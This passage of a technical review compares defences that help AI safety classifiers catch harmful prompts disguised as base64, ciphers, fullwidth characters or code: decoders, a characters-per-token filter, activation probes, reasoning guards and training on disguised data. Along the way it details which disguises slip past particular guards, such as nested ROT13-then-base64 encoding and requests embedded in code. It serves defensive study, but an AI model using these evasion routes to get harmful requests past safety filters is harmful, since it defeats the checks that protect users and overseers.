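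When decoding is exact, the classifier receives the kind of text it handles best. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, WildGuard missed all 100 harmful prompts written in fullwidth characters but blocked about 99 of them in plain text. Normalizing the text with NFKC should therefore fix almost all of these misses, though it would also bring back WildGuard's many false alarms on plain text.

### Where decoding fails or does damage

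A decoder covers only the transforms on its list. The decoding guard in *The Framing Gap* missed a held-out encoding. But adding a decoder is quick and requires no retraining.

Nested encodings need more than one decoding pass. The guard in *DecipherGuard* tries base64 first and skips its Caesar step if the base64 decoding succeeds. If the fern sentence were encoded in ROT13 and then in base64, the guard would pass `Jngre gur srea ba Sevqnl.` to the classifier, still in ROT13. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of AI agents that make payments, recommends applying the decoders repeatedly until the text stops changing and checking the result at every level, but it did not test nested encodings.

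Text is harder to decode when the key is unknown or the substitutions are ambiguous. For example, a common digit spelling writes both i and l as 1, so `411` could mean "all", "ail" or the number 411.

Normalisation can also damage undisguised text. NFKC turns 10² into 102, and *Data interference* (2025), a study of text collections used in linguistics, notes that some call the procedure "destructive" because of this loss of meaning. Some pipelines also strip accents and other combining marks, which changes the Russian "Полей" to "Полеи". *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) recommends targeting the specific patterns that hidden messages use, rather than whole Unicode categories, to spare the legitimate uses of invisible characters mentioned earlier.

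A longer list of lookalike characters does not necessarily improve detection. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared two lists on detectors of AI-written text. Unicode's full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, while a shorter, hand-picked list removed 61.8%. But the full list did not restore detection, and it caused four of the nine detectors to wrongly flag more clean human writing as AI-written. The shorter list did not cause this in any of them. Unicode designed its list for comparing strings, not for producing readable text, and it maps "m" to "rn".

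*DecipherGuard*'s Caesar step carries a similar risk. It tries every shift and keeps the result that looks most like English, so it might garble an ordinary French message. The test could not have revealed this because its harmless prompts were in English.

Developers can limit the damage from normalisation by keeping the original text. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting the raw and normalised text side by side and logging every character that normalisation removed. However, a system that blocks a message when either version triggers the classifier will have false positives from both. If each version has a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate can reach 2%.

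### Counting characters per token

A filter can detect that text is encoded without decoding it. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, proposed a very cheap one that uses only the tokeniser:

characters per token = number of characters ÷ number of tokens

Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of symbols that occur together most often in a large collection of text. Encoded text contains few of these combinations, so its tokens are shorter on average.

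| Text | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fern sentence | 25 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Fern sentence in base64 | 36 | 23 | 1.6 |
| Extract from an English speech | 613 | 128 | 4.8 |
| The same extract in a Caesar cipher | 613 | 294 | 2.1 |

The two lower rows are Zychlinski and Kainan's example, which uses GPT-4o's tokeniser. Their threshold for that tokeniser is 2.92, so the filter would pass the plain speech and flag the cipher.

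They took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public data sets and rewrote each one as a Caesar cipher, base64, binary, reversed text and leetspeak. For each of four tokenisers, they chose the threshold that best separated the ordinary prompts from the rewritten ones. The last column below is an estimate, because the paper reports accuracy and F1 but not the false positive rate.

| Tokeniser | Threshold | Accuracy | Estimated FPR |
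|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

With GPT-4o's tokeniser, accuracy was 99.6% on four quite different encodings. Each comparison used the same ordinary prompts, so the shared errors are probably false alarms on those prompts. Ordinary prompts made up half of each comparison, so the overall error rate of 0.4% would mean a false alarm rate of about 0.8%.

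That rate is low, but encoded messages are rare. If 10 messages in 10,000 were encoded, the filter would flag about 80 ordinary messages as well as the encoded ones. Zychlinski and Kainan also don't describe a separate test set, so the thresholds may fit these prompts better than new ones. The data is mostly English prose and instructions, but real users also paste in code, tables and product numbers, which, like encoded text, may break into short tokens.

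Chinese and Arabic are a known problem for the filter because they have few characters per token even in ordinary writing. Zychlinski and Kainan recognise them by adding GPT-2's older tokeniser, which splits one Chinese character into several meaningless pieces. They do not address disguised Chinese and Arabic, so text in those languages would largely escape the filter.

When an encoded passage is inside an ordinary message, the surrounding text raises the average again. Zychlinski and Kainan handle this by averaging over a sliding window of, for example, five tokens, and report that the method works on texts as short as about three tokens. But a long message contains many windows, and each can cause a false alarm. If the false positive rate were 0.8% per window, a harmless message with 100 independent windows would trigger the filter 55% of the time. Overlapping windows are not independent,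 so the figure would be lower, but Zychlinski and Kainan report no false positive rate for the sliding window.

The filter detects unusual text, not harm, so blocking what it flags would amount to the ban on encoded text discussed earlier. It is more useful for deciding which messages need a decoder or a stronger classifier. Zychlinski and Kainan also suggest using it to clean training data, where it could find encoded rows that nobody has tagged.

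### Reading the guarded model's activations

A probe avoids much of the reading gap because it uses the guarded model's own processing. As the model reads each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. Cunningham and colleagues join the lists from all layers into one long vector ψ and compute

probability of harm = σ(*W* · ψ + *b*)

Training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A separate classifier has to reread the text from the beginning, whereas the probe only computes one extra weighted sum per token.

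Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

One study compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system. The training data included no exchanges from these people. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe when each classifier's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public chatbot dataset. The probe did better than the smaller external classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

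The probe and the larger classifier together did better than either alone. Their scores on the attacks were less similar to each other than the two external classifiers' scores were, so each could catch some attacks that the other missed. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

The production system uses this combination in two stages:

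1. The probe scores every exchange as the model reads and writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In a month of traffic, this happened for about 5.5% of exchanges.
3. The system combines the two scores as 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier), where *z* is the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, and refuses if the result is too high.

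This system uses about one fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier that is Cunningham and colleagues' baseline. Escalating 5.5% of traffic would by itself reduce compute 18-fold if the escalated exchanges were of average length. Much of the remaining reduction probably comes from a newer external classifier and more efficient software, which had already cut that classifier's compute to about a third. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds roughly 1% extra compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

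Under this design, disguised text that the probe misses never reaches the external classifier, however good that classifier is. When the probe does flag the text, an external classifier that cannot read it can cancel the flag. For example, if the probe gives log-odds of 3 (a 95% chance of harm) and the classifier gives −4 (a 2% chance), the combined score is −0.15, slightly below even odds. Cunningham and colleagues do not report results by encoding, so it is unclear how often either problem occurs.

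A probe also requires access to the model's activations, which a company using a model through an online service usually lacks. A probe trained on one model will not work on the next, so the developer has to train a new one for each model.

### Does a probe recognise harm in disguised text?

A probe learns from the activations that its training texts produce. Even if the guarded model can interpret a base64 message, it may represent the meaning in a form absent from those activations. The probe, like a text classifier, would then have to generalise beyond its training data.

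The cipher experiments by He and colleagues, described earlier, are the best evidence that this problem can be small once a model reads a cipher well. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports the same pattern. But in both cases, researchers had trained the model on the cipher. A model that learned an encoding incidentally during pretraining may represent it less clearly.

Zhang and colleagues' results from probing Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, described earlier, are less encouraging. A conventional significance test suggested that probes trained on plain text worked on 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. The researchers then checked whether the probe was responding to prompt length, whether it scored clearly higher than on encodings the base model could not decode, and whether it was only recognising prompts from its training. Only three encodings for Llama Guard and four for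 WildGuard passed these checks, and none was a true cipher.

The probe's lack of a reliable signal is partly explained by the base models' inability to decode most of the encodings. But it also gave no reliable signal on four of the seven encodings that Llama Guard's base model could at least partly read. The discarded results were also the most striking. On one Caesar cipher, the probe seemed to show that Llama Guard had recognised harm in 77 of 100 prompts and blocked none, although its base model could not decode that cipher. A developer who skipped these checks could easily conclude that a probe covers ciphers when it does not.

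*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tests a way to help probes generalise that adds little computation. After the user's message, the system appends a short instruction to classify the message, reads the activations at the end of the instruction, and then discards the instruction, so the model's reply does not change. On attack data sets left out of training, this raised the average AUROC by up to about four points. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC rose from about 0.80 to 0.90 on one data set and from 0.81 to 0.91 on another. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the act of classifying seems to matter more than the words. The gains were much smaller on Qwen3.5 9B, where the probe was already accurate. The data sets tested unfamiliar attacks, not specifically unfamiliar encodings.

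### Guards that decode or reason before the verdict

A classifier that answers with a single word has to decode and judge a text at once. Other guards write out what the message means, or reason about it, before giving a verdict. This can handle disguises that a program can't reverse with a fixed rule, such as a request rewritten as formal logic.

In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked the guarded model to restate each message as a plain request, without answering it, and passed the restatement to one of five guards. When harmful requests arrived as text inside images, WildGuard blocked 92% when given an exact transcript but only about 69% when given the restatement. The restatements lost information, preserving about 40% of the important words compared with about 80% for the transcripts. Restating did reduce the false alarm rate on a set of sensitive but harmless prompts,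 from 69% to about 48%.

The guards were particularly weak on program code. They blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text but only 43.4% when the same requests were embedded in code. Restating those requests first lowered the rate further, to between 18% and 27%. Code also significantly reduced the block rates of ThinkGuard and GuardReasoner-VL, the two of the five guards that reason before their verdict, so reasoning does not ensure that a guard recognises a familiar request in an unfamiliar form. Only Llama Guard 3 blocked as many harmful requests in code as in plain text, but it also flagged 61% of harmless requests in the same kind of code, compared with 10% in plain text.

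Checking the original message as well as the restatement caught more attacks, but with most of the guards, the system then refused 83% to 91% of the sensitive harmless prompts. The model being guarded refused about 26% on its own.

Extra model calls also take time. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), a study of AI systems that process security logs, tested a guard whose instructions mention encoded content. The guard raised detection of malicious instructions from 13.3% to 100% in base64 and from 25% to 95% in text with homoglyphs. The median time per log rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because a log that passes requires three model calls in a row. The guard may have reacted partly to the encoding itself. It wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless logs, but that rate is weak evidence of how it treats harmless logs that contain encoded text.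 *SingGuard-NSFA* combines written reasoning with a fast classifier, which could limit such delays.

### Decoding and training on the same classifier

*DecipherGuard* comes closest to directly comparing decoding with training on disguised text. It tests Llama Guard 3 unchanged, with a decoder in front, after training on attack prompts, and with both the decoder and the training. Three of the ten attack types disguise the text, using base64, Caesar ciphers or translation into Zulu. The false positive rates below are calculated from the paper's combined score.

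| Version of Llama Guard 3 | Attacks caught | FPR on plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.7% | 0.1% |
| With decoder | 76.2% | 0.1% |
| With training on attacks | 92.3% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.1% | 1.1% |

The decoder could help with only three of the ten types, which is partly why training looks far better. Assuming the decoder left catch rates on the other seven unchanged, it raised the average on those three from 13% to about 75%. Llama Guard catches 82% of the same requests in plain text, so the decoder achieved most of the improvement that decoding could provide.

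The paper doesn't break down the trained version's results by type. Even if all its misses were on the three disguised types, it caught at least 74% of those attacks. Training therefore did at least about as well as decoding on these disguises, and it also covered attacks that a decoder cannot undo.

However, the comparison has a serious gap because it cannot rule out that the classifier learned to flag anything in base64. The training set consisted of 940 attack prompts, all labeled "unsafe", and the false alarm test would not have revealed the problem because its 2,000 harmless prompts were in plain English. The decoder avoids this problem because it turns harmless base64 into plain text before the verdict. All ten attack types also appeared in training, so the comparison did not test performance on new disguises.

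Decoding added 37.7 milliseconds to the 333 milliseconds the trained classifier took. Trying the Caesar shifts took nearly all of the added time, while decoding base64 took 0.2 milliseconds.

### What is left for augmentation

The table compares the methods by what they do with a disguise that the developer did not anticipate.

| Method | New disguises | Main source of false alarms | Added cost |
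|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Mostly those close to a trained one | Shortcuts based on how text looks | Training time |
| Normalisation | None until someone adds a decoder | Damaged text, and the classifier's errors on plain text | Very small for standard encodings |
| Characters per token | Those that break text into short tokens | Any unusual text, harmful or not | Almost none |
| Probe | Those the guarded model can read, if the probe generalises | Sensitive but harmless topics | Almost none, plus access to the model |
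| Guard that decodes or reasons | Those the guard can work out | Over-cautious verdicts, especially after checking two versions | One or more model calls |

The methods should work well in sequence, though no study discussed here has tested the full sequence. A program first decodes the standard encodings exactly and keeps the original text. The token count is then used to flag text that is still unreadable, and the probe scores every exchange. If either check flags an exchange, the system sends both the original and the decoded text to the stronger classifier. Sending unreadable text onward even when the probe score is low closes part of the gap in the two-stage design, but it uses more compute because the stronger classifier runs more often.

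Base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding, fullwidth letters and Caesar ciphers then need little augmentation. The same may be true of text typed in the wrong keyboard layout, although HiveTraceGuard-Pro relies on training for it. A program could convert the text back and keep whichever version looks like Russian, though letters that share a key with punctuation would cause some ambiguity.

Augmentation remains the main defence when no program can recover the original text with certainty, as with random symbols in place of letters, spelling by sound, ambiguous transliteration, and digits mixed into ordinary words. Such text is still partly readable, so a small classifier can learn from it. Augmentation also suits code and other formatting, because the structure may be part of the request and a decoder that removes it may remove evidence the classifier needs. Neither augmentation nor decoding suits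 ciphers with an unknown key, and a probe can help with these only if the guarded model can read them.

A developer who uses both methods should not normalise the training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another study of AI-text detection, found that normalising it removed the disguised examples the classifier was meant to learn from. Its final classifier trains on raw text and normalises only in use. A few examples of the standard encodings are also worth keeping in the training data, because one missing symbol in a base64 reply can make an exact decoder fail.
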